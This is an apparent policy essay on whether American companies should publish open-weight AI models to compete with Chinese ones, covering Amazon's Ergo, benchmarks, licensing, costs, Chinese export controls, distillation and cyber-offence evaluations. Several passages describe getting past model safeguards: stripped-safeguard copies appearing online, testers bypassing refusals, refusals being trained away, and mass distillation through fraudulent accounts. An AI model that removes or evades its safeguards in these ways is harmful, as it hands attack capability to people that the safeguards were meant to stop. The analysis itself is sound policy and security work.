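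Mistral led in new derivatives at the end of 2023 and Llama in the second half of 2024, but neither stayed ahead for two years. Qwen may become the first to do so, but only because Alibaba has kept releasing new models. To gain more than hosting fees, chip sales and some influence over technical methods, American developers would probably have to publish competitive models every few months for at least three years, and they might not have that long in a fast takeoff. Meta's experience suggests that if they stopped halfway, they would lose most new projects within about 18 months.

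## Whether American developers can compete, and who pays

On December 1, 2026, Amazon joined the American companies trying to publish competitive open models. Its model, Ergo, is built for programming and for agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, already offered more than 100 open-weight models, but *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Ergo is the first it built from scratch. *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that customers had been asking AWS for an open-weight model from an American provider. This is the seller's account of demand, but Amazon presumably expected some customers to use Ergo.

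### Ergo against Kimi

In its announcement, Amazon (2026) published scores for Ergo and its main Chinese rival, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 12 tests. Higher is better on all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, is included here for reference.

| Test | Kind of work | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE | Amazon's own | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon | Amazon's own | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 |
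| Code Quality | Amazon's own | 32.1 | 28.1 | 49.6 |
| DeepSWE | Programming | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Programming | 31.5 | 29.3 | 62.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming | 46.2 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| ProgramBench | Programming | 23.5 | 24.1 | 68.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 |
| FrontierML | Machine learning | 24.5 | 29.6 | 57.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Office work | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 |
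| GDPval-AA 1.0 | Office work | 86.2 | 89.0 | 90.8 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 | Office work | 1615 | 1672 | 1797 |

Kimi scores higher than Ergo on eight of the nine public tests, two of them by 14 points or more. Ergo scores slightly higher on the ninth, FrontierSWE v2, and beats Kimi on all three of Amazon's own tests.

Amazon considers its own tests the most objective because it kept their data out of training. But it drew the tasks from its own businesses, so Ergo may do well on them simply because it suits Amazon's idea of good work. The scores of closed models give Amazon's view some support. Ergo and Kimi both score higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, but on AI SWE Opus beats Ergo by about 20 points and Kimi by about 27. Developers of open models may be training for the well-known public tests, which would inflate Ergo's scores on those tests as well as Kimi's.

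Artificial Analysis's independent index also favors Kimi, giving it 47 points to Ergo's 38, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). Ergo is therefore probably the weaker model, though close enough for many programming jobs. It was faster and cheaper on AI SWE, averaging 14.3 minutes and $1.41 per task, against 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for Kimi. KIberblick points out that Amazon left DeepSeek out of its comparison. It sees no compelling reason for anyone already running Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek to switch, but thinks Ergo will interest companies that need an American supplier for compliance reasons.

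### What Ergo's users can do with it

Ergo's license lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, including inside commercial products. But a company that hosts it for others needs a separate contract with Amazon if its total revenue, including that of affiliated firms, exceeds $20 million in 12 months. A large company that sells access to Ergo as a sideline would need such a contract, while one that only uses Ergo in its own customer-support chat would not. The license also forbids users to bypass the safeguards, but KIberblick found versions without them on Hugging Face within a day of the release.

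The license doesn't specify which country's law or courts apply, and customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain contract with an Amazon company in Luxembourg. Dean Ball has noted that American open-source licenses helped spread American legal customs, but Ergo's license does less to bring disputes into American courts.

Few organizations can run Ergo on their own machines. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion at a time. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 chips or eight B200s. Assuming a B200 rents for $4 an hour, eight cost about $280,000 a year. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, so the same money would buy about 93 billion output tokens, ignoring input. Most customers will find it cheaper to pay Amazon by the token.

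Adopters also need staff who can maintain the model. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, rates open weights 8 out of 10 for operational control, but warns that users who can't maintain a system themselves will hand the work to a service provider and give up some of that control. European customers face another problem, because AWS's European regions offer Ergo only through global routing, which may send their questions to data centers anywhere in the world. A German hospital that must keep its records in the European Union would have to run Ergo itself or find another host.

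### The other American models

Several other American developers publish weights, for different reasons.

| Developer | Example of an open model | What mainly pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters, October 2026 | Advertising |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion, March 2026 | Chip sales |
| OpenAI | GPT-OSS, 20 and 120 billion, August 2025 | Closed models and investors |
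| Arcee AI | Trinity Large, 400 billion, January 2026 | Investors and paid services |
| Ai2 | Olmo 3, 7 and 32 billion, November 2025 | Philanthropy, public grants and Nvidia |

Reflection, a startup, raised $2 billion in October 2025 from investors including Nvidia to build open models near the frontier.

Nvidia's *Scale Agentic Coding Workflows with Meta's Muse Spark Open* (2026) describes Meta's model as built for programming, with 42 billion parameters active at a time. In Amazon's tests, Meta's model scored 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 46.2 for Ergo and 0 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but it beat Ergo by a tenth of a point on GDPval. Amazon had an interest in the results, and Nemotron's users may not want a programming agent. The smaller Nemotron 3 Super had one of the strongest launches of early 2026 by downloads.

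Olmo comes closest to what Nathan Lambert called for in 2025, and helps researchers most, because Ai2 publishes the training data and code along with the weights.

American developers now have a strong large model, Ergo, but most of Qwen's downloads are of its small models. A student with one graphics card can't replace a small Qwen model with Ergo, which is 626 gigabytes. The smaller versions of GPT-OSS and Olmo would fit on the card, as would Google's Gemma, so American developers do compete for these users. But they would have to keep releasing new small models to stay competitive, and a company that makes its money from large servers has less reason to do that.

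### Who pays for a free model

A company has to recover the cost of training a model, and it needs a reason to publish the model as well as a reason to train it. Amazon's reasons to train Ergo look fairly durable. LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) says that Amazon wants its own models to be good and open enough for its needs and its customers'. But Amazon could meet its own needs with a closed model.

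Publishing the weights attracts customers who want the freedom to leave, though most will still rent the model. Amazon also wants them to use its own Trainium chips. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Ergo produces more than 400 tokens per second on the standard service and 2,200 in a "Turbo" mode that runs on new Amazon hardware. But Amazon plans to make other companies' models run this fast too. If those models fill its data centers, Amazon can stop publishing Ergo and still sell computing power.

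Nvidia's motive is broader, because nearly any popular model can increase demand for its chips. It gains from helping Meta as well as from publishing its own Nemotron models. Chinese models increase that demand too, so Nvidia has little commercial reason to care whether the most popular open model is American. It would have less reason to pay for models if closed developers bought every chip it could make, or if customers designed their own chips, as Amazon has.

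An open model can bring OpenAI goodwill and introduce developers to its products, but a good enough one would take sales from its closed models, so OpenAI has less reason to release an open model as it improves. Meta doesn't depend on selling access to models, but it has still changed its mind about releasing them openly. It became known for open weights with Llama, kept Muse Spark 1.1 closed, and then published Muse Spark Open. Its advertising business can pay for open releases for a long time but doesn't require them.

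Arcee and Reflection have to earn money by customizing their models, hosting them or helping companies run them. The software company Red Hat built a large business this way around Linux, the free operating system. But many companies share the cost of improving Linux, while one company usually pays for an entire training run and has to pay for another when a rival publishes a better model. Arcee spent about $20 million in total on Trinity Large and the smaller Trinity models, so a startup can afford to compete at some level. Investors who pay for larger runs may eventually want the company to keep its best model closed.

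Public funding could continue after these commercial motives end, and it could pay for things companies have little reason to provide, such as open training data and small models in many languages. Lambert's ATOM Project called for at least one lab with 10,000 or more leading-edge GPUs. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost about $175 million a year, before salaries and data. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the four largest American technology companies spent $350 billion on AI in 2025, which is at least 2,000 times as much.

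Public funding has been smaller. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation committed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project at Ai2 to build open models for science. At the same price, the government's share would cover about five months' rent on the chips Lambert asked for. A new Congress or president can also cancel public funding, so an open lab that depends on one grant could fail as suddenly as a company could change its strategy.

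### Why Chinese labs publish

Chinese companies face the same costs with less money. By Cheung and Wang's count, China's large technology companies invested under $40 billion in AI in 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was therefore two years behind.

Publishing partly makes up for this, because developers elsewhere improve the models at their own expense and other companies serve them from their own data centers. Publishing also helps Chinese chipmakers, which can adapt their hardware and software directly to the published weights. The benefit to chipmakers is long-term, because Liang says it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and production is limited.

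Reputation is another motive. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed course after DeepSeek's R1 became famous. Li Zixuan, its director of product, said a company can win attention with an open model and then earn money from partnerships and from selling access. Z.ai also needed Americans' trust. Li said "people just don't accept your API", meaning the paid online access that closed developers sell. If Li is right, American distrust of Chinese companies is one reason those companies give their models away.

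The Chinese state has its own reasons to support open models. Ministries, banks and the military can run a published model offline, test it on classified data and keep it whatever its developer does. Beijing also offers open models to other countries as development aid. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries that accept such models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them, which he calls "using technology to carry rules". American supporters of open weights make much the same claim about influence, and there is equally little evidence for either side's claim.

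These motives vary between companies. Moonshot, which is short of chips, gains a lot when others host Kimi. Alibaba has a large cloud business and can sell access itself. It withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max, and in January 2026 Chinese media described a dispute between its engineers, who wanted to publish all the weights, and its managers, who put more value on revenue from selling access. ByteDance has kept its Doubao models closed throughout.

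In mid-November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. It had also withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max. Alibaba still publishes the weights of smaller models, and may end up with a range like Google's, in which smaller models are open and flagships are closed.

### Beijing's limits

The Chinese government has also been considering limits of its own. Cheung and Wang describe a "tiered governance" approach that was gaining support by August 2026. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed one version at a meeting convened by China's highest court. Under his proposal, developers would only have to file paperwork for basic models. Frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and those most important to national security would in principle stay closed. Another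 scholar, Huang Li, wants to bar developers from publishing weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

The Ministry of Commerce had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. In a speech that July, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing wanted both open source and control and had not decided how to balance them. On October 1, Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, wrote that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable.

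Two weeks later the ministry published draft export controls (商务部, 2026). They would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt, so the controls wouldn't cover the Qwen and Kimi models already released openly.

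A new release is a different matter. Under the ministry's explanation, reported by 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a company that open-sources AI technology would get an automatic license, with approval practically as soon as it reports the export. The controls also treat the ways of selling a model abroad differently:

- A company would need a license to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's own servers.
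- It could get an automatic license if it used its own cloud abroad, because the ministry considers this less risky.
- It would need no license to sell access over the internet or to offer a lightweight version that runs on users' devices.

The draft therefore makes it easy to publish weights and even easier to sell access, which suits a company that wants to keep its best model closed. It is strictest about private installation of a closed model, which might appeal to a foreign bank or ministry.

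Automatic licensing would not help with technologies on the prohibited list, which include using AI to generate and mutate malicious code. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the list would also cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve defense, central government or critical infrastructure. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would be restricted. A strong programming model can do that and may be able to write malware too, so the effect of the controls depends largely on whether officials apply these categories to general-purpose models or only to specialized tools.

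The public could comment until November 15, but a registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies and give the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. The requirement covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. That wording fits a contract with a known customer better than a public download, which has no single recipient.

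The government could still use the automatic license as a means of control. Once companies have to report each open release, it can stop approving some of them without designing a new system. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is letting releases continue while making clear that it can stop them. CNAS also put its "closing door" as a question. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, nearly three weeks after the draft appeared, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). So far, a leading Chinese model has stayed closed more because Alibaba wants to sell access than because of the export controls.

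### If China stopped publishing its best models

If Chinese companies pulled back from open weights, they would most likely keep their flagships closed and continue publishing smaller models. Ergo or a successor could then become the strongest open model, and companies that run demanding software would have good reason to switch to it as Kimi K3.1 Pro became outdated. Users of small models would have much less reason to leave Qwen, so China would keep most of the downloads even as America led among large open models.

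A complete Chinese retreat from open models would open the rest of the market, including the national language projects that have begun to choose Qwen. At first, it would also hurt the many American companies that build on Chinese models. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warned that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper open alternative. If that alternative disappeared, some of its users would turn to closed American models, so American companies could gain customers without releasing open models themselves.

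That would weaken the geopolitical case for backing open models. It would also make each release a more serious decision, since a strong American model would give people abilities they couldn't already get from a downloadable Chinese one. The need for independent research and for models that run offline would remain.

A Chinese retreat would also remove much of the pressure on American companies to keep publishing model weights. If nobody else offered a good open model, Amazon would have less reason to give away Ergo's successor and could charge more for a closed one. Nvidia would be an exception, because it would lose the Chinese models that now help sell its chips. Public support might therefore matter most when Congress saw the least urgency in paying for it. The government could guard against this by signing multiyear contracts while Chinese competition is still strong, and paying for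 each model only after its developer has published the weights.

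## What an American release gives to rivals

The marginal capability of a release is what it lets people do that they couldn't do with the models already available. When Amazon published Ergo on December 1, 2026, anyone could already download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beats Ergo on most public tests, so a criminal or a foreign laboratory had little reason to want Ergo. If Amazon had published a model as strong as Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model that week, it would have immediately given them about three months of progress.

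For one person and one task, the definition comes down to a subtraction:

marginal capability = the new model's score − the best score among models that person can already use

A release adds no new ability for someone who can already use a stronger model, and the best model available differs from person to person. A bank in Ohio can already rent Fable 5.2, so an equally strong open model would give it more privacy and independence but no new ability. A hacker whose account Anthropic has closed may be left with Kimi, and would gain the full difference between Kimi and the released model. Alibaba's engineers can use the company's in-house models, including Qwen4-Max, so an American release might give them less than the public rankings suggest.

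### How far open models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. On December 3, Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, had 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American open model, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Ergo was therefore about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

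These lags grow when a model isn't updated. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. At release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind, so an American open model has been much closer to the frontier than Ergo is now.

Other general measures give similar results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag from January to late May 2026 at four months, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, using data from METR, a research group that measures the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can.

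Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, with five attempts at each, and had them attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did better on the short tasks than on the network attack. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and because a model may stall there because it lacks planning ability rather than hacking skill.

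| Test | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Strongest open models, on average | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks, September 2026 | Open models in general | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Short hacking tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
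| Simulated network attack, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| Combined hacking tests, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

It is hard to tell whether the gap is closing. AISI's figures suggest that open models were catching up in hacking, where it had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Mozilla's figures also suggest that open models are catching up, since the length of task they can handle doubles every 3.9 months. But the average lag in general ability, as measured by Epoch AI, was around three months in October 2025 and four the following May.

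The true gap may also be wider than most of these figures show. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on those whose questions are private. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, and the difference suggests that developers of open models do this more. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. His figures compare open models with those customers can rent, so they may understate the lag behind the models labs have in private.

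### The price of taking the lead

The best model that people can download scores 337 points on Raschka's scale, so an American developer could release a model up to that level without raising the maximum. A release at Fable 5.2's level would give anyone who depends on open models a gain of 31 points. America's open models are now behind, so improving them poses little security risk, but that risk will rise if the strategy succeeds and they take the lead.

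This would matter less if America could win users without leading, and it probably can win some, since some customers want an American supplier. An American model that only matched rival models would therefore bring some of the benefits of adoption while giving rivals almost nothing.

But a tie is hard to aim for, because a developer has to plan a model months ahead without knowing what Moonshot or DeepSeek will have published by the time the model is ready. If the developer aims to match the next Kimi and finishes first, it can publish immediately and take the lead, or wait and lose users. If it published and the next Kimi came out six weeks later, attackers would have had that level of ability six weeks sooner. That might be acceptable for translation or accounting, but six weeks is a long time for a hacker whose targets have not yet patched their software.

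An American release could also speed up the Chinese model that follows it, if Chinese engineers learn from the weights or train on the model's answers. So the release could give attackers only a short head start but help competitors for longer.

### When a weaker model still adds something

A single score hides several ways in which a release can help rivals even if a stronger open model exists.

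The published files show rival engineers a model's architecture, such as how many parameters Ergo has and how many it uses at a time. They show much less about how the developer trained it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's announcement of the model gave no details of the architecture changes, training data or amount of computing, so outsiders can attribute the improvement only to more and better reinforcement learning. An American company can withhold the same details. Ai2 does publish the full recipe for its Olmo models, but they are small and far from the frontier, so Chinese labs probably learn little new from them.

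A model can also be mediocre overall and unusually good at something dangerous. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads open models on the Progress Index, but it scored 81% on Moonshot's own hacking test, behind DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Someone who judged V4.1-Flash by its general score would have underestimated its hacking ability. None of the 12 tests in Amazon's comparison of Ergo with Kimi measures hacking, so they can't establish that Ergo adds nothing in that area. Evaluators would need to repeat the subtraction for each dangerous ability.

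Price is the third complication. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could afford about 70 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as closed models released months earlier, and repeating an attack doesn't help if the model always fails at the same step. But against thousands of poorly defended targets, a cheap model could do more damage than a better, more expensive one.

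Ergo also needs less memory than Kimi. Its smallest version needs 626 gigabytes, while Kimi K3 needs about 1.6 terabytes at the same compression. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The small American models that would win students back from Qwen could therefore bring these older abilities to many more machines, though Qwen's own small models already do much of this.

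### What withholding has protected

In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organizations to prepare for faster AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers that the agencies believe nobody can keep powerful hacking abilities out of the wrong hands any longer, and agrees.

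Tests a month later supported this only in part. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, together tested Kimi K3 and the best American closed models on 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The models had to develop each flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and K3 never did.

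On the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the leading models. So once Moonshot published K3's weights, anyone could download a model that could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network by itself, if given a way in. Breaking into well-built software such as Chrome was still mostly limited to closed models.

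The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal with an ordinary account would have got less help from them, so the scores understate the difference between renting and downloading a frontier model.

Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's test, up from 33.3% for K3. The test asks a model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, and every solution required arbitrary code execution. Moonshot's test is probably much easier than the Chrome one, since K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks and none of the Chrome tasks. The new score therefore doesn't show that K3.1 Pro can break into Chrome as well as the closed models could in July. Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

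Keeping America's strongest models closed has therefore delayed the spread of most hacking abilities, probably by three to seven months. The delay ends once people can download an equivalent model. AISI describes this period as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare.

The window is less useful if defenders are slow. Firefox's developers publish the code of some security fixes before the update reaches users, and Epoch AI tested whether an open model could exploit the delay. GLM-5.3 turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Keeping American models closed does not protect against attacks like this, because an open model can already carry them out. Firefox's users would gain more from faster updates.

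### What leaks out of closed models

Distillation shortens the window. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid service. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match, so a typical account would not have looked very suspicious. Defense One (2026) reports that OpenAI told members of Congress the same month that it had evidence of continuing attempts by DeepSeek, which was using new ways to hide them.

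Companies' countermeasures had not ended distillation by summer. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest known distillation attack, and Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that America can stop the practice. The accusers sell closed models and want the government to act, so they have a reason to make the problem look serious. But Google has reported similar attempts against Gemini, and the White House has reached the same conclusion. Chinese labs almost certainly distill American models, though how much they gain from it is less clear.

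Kimi K3 gives some idea of how much rivals gain from an American model. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out around June 9 and was off the market for 18 days from June 12, after the Commerce Department's order. Moonshot unveiled K3 in mid-July, so it could have used the public service for less than three weeks. That was enough time to collect a great deal of training material but hardly enough to build a model around it. On the Progress Index, K3 matched the level closed models had reached in about late April, before Fable 5 came out. If Moonshot did copy Fable, the copying helped but did not make K3 as capable as Fable.

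The White House similarly said in an April memo that distillation lets foreign developers release products that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". The wider gap on private tests fits this claim, though training for public tests would produce the same pattern. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain K3's weakness at hacking. That is plausible, because closed models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves a copier few good answers to learn from.

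Publishing a model's weights would remove these obstacles. A lab that downloads a model needs no fraudulent accounts, can generate as many answers as its chips allow, and can train away the refusals. It also gets abilities that the developer would otherwise have hidden from it. A published frontier model would be much more useful to a Chinese lab than what it can distill. Ergo would be of little use because Kimi already gives better answers.

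But a lab that can't copy an ability may develop it on its own. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's improvement at hacking to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. If that is right, Moonshot, a Chinese company, closed much of the gap within three months through its own training.

### What a shortage of chips prevents

A published model needs chips to run, and Chinese companies have far fewer advanced chips than American companies do. How much this shortage limits them depends on what they want to do.

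The cost of computing would not deter a criminal gang, let alone an intelligence agency, when a long run costs $46 and a browser exploit costs $1,000. The $10,000 a day that Nathan Lambert estimated for a model the size of Claude Mythos is not much of a barrier either, because many users can share the same chips and cloud companies rent out open models by the token.

Serving customers takes more chips, and Moonshot soon ran out of capacity for Kimi K3. But other organizations can host a published model, as Scientific American notes. If a Chinese company published its own version of an American model, a chip shortage in China would limit how many people the company could serve itself, but not necessarily how many people used the model.

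Research needs the most computing power. Renting a server that can run Ergo costs about $280,000 a year, so a lab that wanted 1,000 of them to write code and run experiments would pay about $280 million a year, not including the chips for the experiments themselves. Only governments and large companies can afford this, and export controls on chips make it harder for the Chinese ones.

Further training falls between serving customers and full-scale research. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more computing used in the last stage of training. The extra training raised its hacking score from a third to four fifths within about three months and improved it in many other areas. Moonshot did this with its own weights, but a well-equipped lab could do the same with somebody else's. That lab would skip the earlier training, which a company short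 of chips would most like to avoid. The chip shortage therefore slows rivals but also makes good published weights more valuable to them.

Chip controls can also be evaded, if Kratsios is right that Moonshot used banned Nvidia servers in Thailand. But smuggled or rented chips cost money and are hard to get in large numbers, while anyone can copy model weights at almost no cost.

### Safeguards that go out with the weights

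The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train the refusals away. Some open models have hardly any to remove. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers easily got past the refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

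Training an American model to refuse more often would stop only people who run it without modifying it, so analysts estimating how much a release adds to rivals' existing capabilities should assume the refusals have been removed.

Another approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from two stages of training while keeping the general programming tasks. For comparison, it also trained a version with the material left in, and it gave each model three attempts at each task in its hacking test.

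| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen 57.2 points over K3. The cuts prevented 9.5 points of that rise, about a sixth. Most of the skill apparently came with learning to program well. Maier considers the effect modest because 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

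The effect looks larger to an attacker, because the published model fails 19% of the time, twice the uncut model's 9.5%. If an attack needed five such exploits in a row and each succeeded independently, it would work 61% of the time with the uncut model and 35% of the time with the published one. But an attacker who fails can usually try again, so the real difference would be smaller.

Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. By its own test it succeeded, because K3.1 Pro did not beat the 85.7% that DeepSeek's open model had already scored on hacking. The uncut version would have beaten it by 4.8 points. K3.1 Pro still became the strongest open model overall. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that at launch only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's main index. A developer can thus lead open models in general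 ability without leading them in hacking, so a successful release gives rivals less help with hacking than its general scores imply.

An American company could adopt the same rule by comparing its model with the best open one on each dangerous ability, and removing training material until its model adds nothing to what the open one can already do. If it trained from scratch, it could filter everything, so it might get better results than Moonshot, which built K3.1 Pro on K3 and could not take out what K3 had already learned. Filtering would probably work better for biology than for hacking, because most customers don't need a model that knows how to grow a virus, while hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

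Filtering material out of a model's training data is harder to undo than training the model to refuse requests. Someone who wants to restore the lost skill has to supply the missing material and pay for the training, which rules out most amateurs. A capable hacking group might manage it, and an intelligence agency certainly could. Before relying on a filter, evaluators would have to estimate how much effort it takes to restore the skill, and they can't get that from a score for the model as published.

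The developer can also keep an unfiltered version. Moonshot has one that solved 90.5% of the tasks. An American company could host such a version on its own servers and offer it to vetted defenders, while everyone else downloads the filtered weights. That would avoid the problem Hugging Face had in July, when closed models refused to help it investigate an attack.

No filter of this kind helps against a rival lab that wants a model to write code, run experiments and train a successor. Customers want the model for these same general abilities, so a developer can't remove them without ruining its product.

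## How takeoff speed changes the balance

Suppose the best open-weight model can always do what the best closed model could do six months earlier. If AI starts improving five times as fast, the capability gap between them will grow from six months of progress at today's pace to 30. The gap will take six months to grow that large, because the lag will include some slower months until then. Two months after the speed-up, for example, the lag will cover four months at the old pace and two at the new one, making the gap equal to 14 months of progress at today's pace.

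The factor of five is an assumption, but some people expect a larger one. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some economic models predict many years of progress in a few months once AI agents do AI research.

Now suppose that a dangerous ability, such as designing a new virus, lies 24 months of ordinary progress beyond today's best closed model.

| | Today's pace | Five times the pace, with open models still six months behind | Five times the pace for closed models only |
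|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models reach the ability after | 24 months | 4.8 months | 4.8 months |
| Open models reach it after | 30 months | 10.8 months | 30 months |
| Closed models' lead at that point, in months of today's progress | 6 | 30 | 126 |

If open developers also speed up in a fast takeoff, their models still fall further behind the frontier, which makes them less attractive to customers and a weaker check on the leading labs. But anyone can download the dangerous ability after 11 months instead of 30. If open developers stay at today's pace, the public gets the ability no sooner than before, and by then the frontier is more than ten years of ordinary progress ahead.

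The outcome would probably fall between these two cases. Open developers can also use AI to speed up their research, but most have fewer chips to run it on. An American frontier release would help them keep up.

### Adoption needs years that may not be there

If the larger benefits of adoption take at least three years of competitive releases to appear, a program that began now would not start to produce them until the end of 2029.

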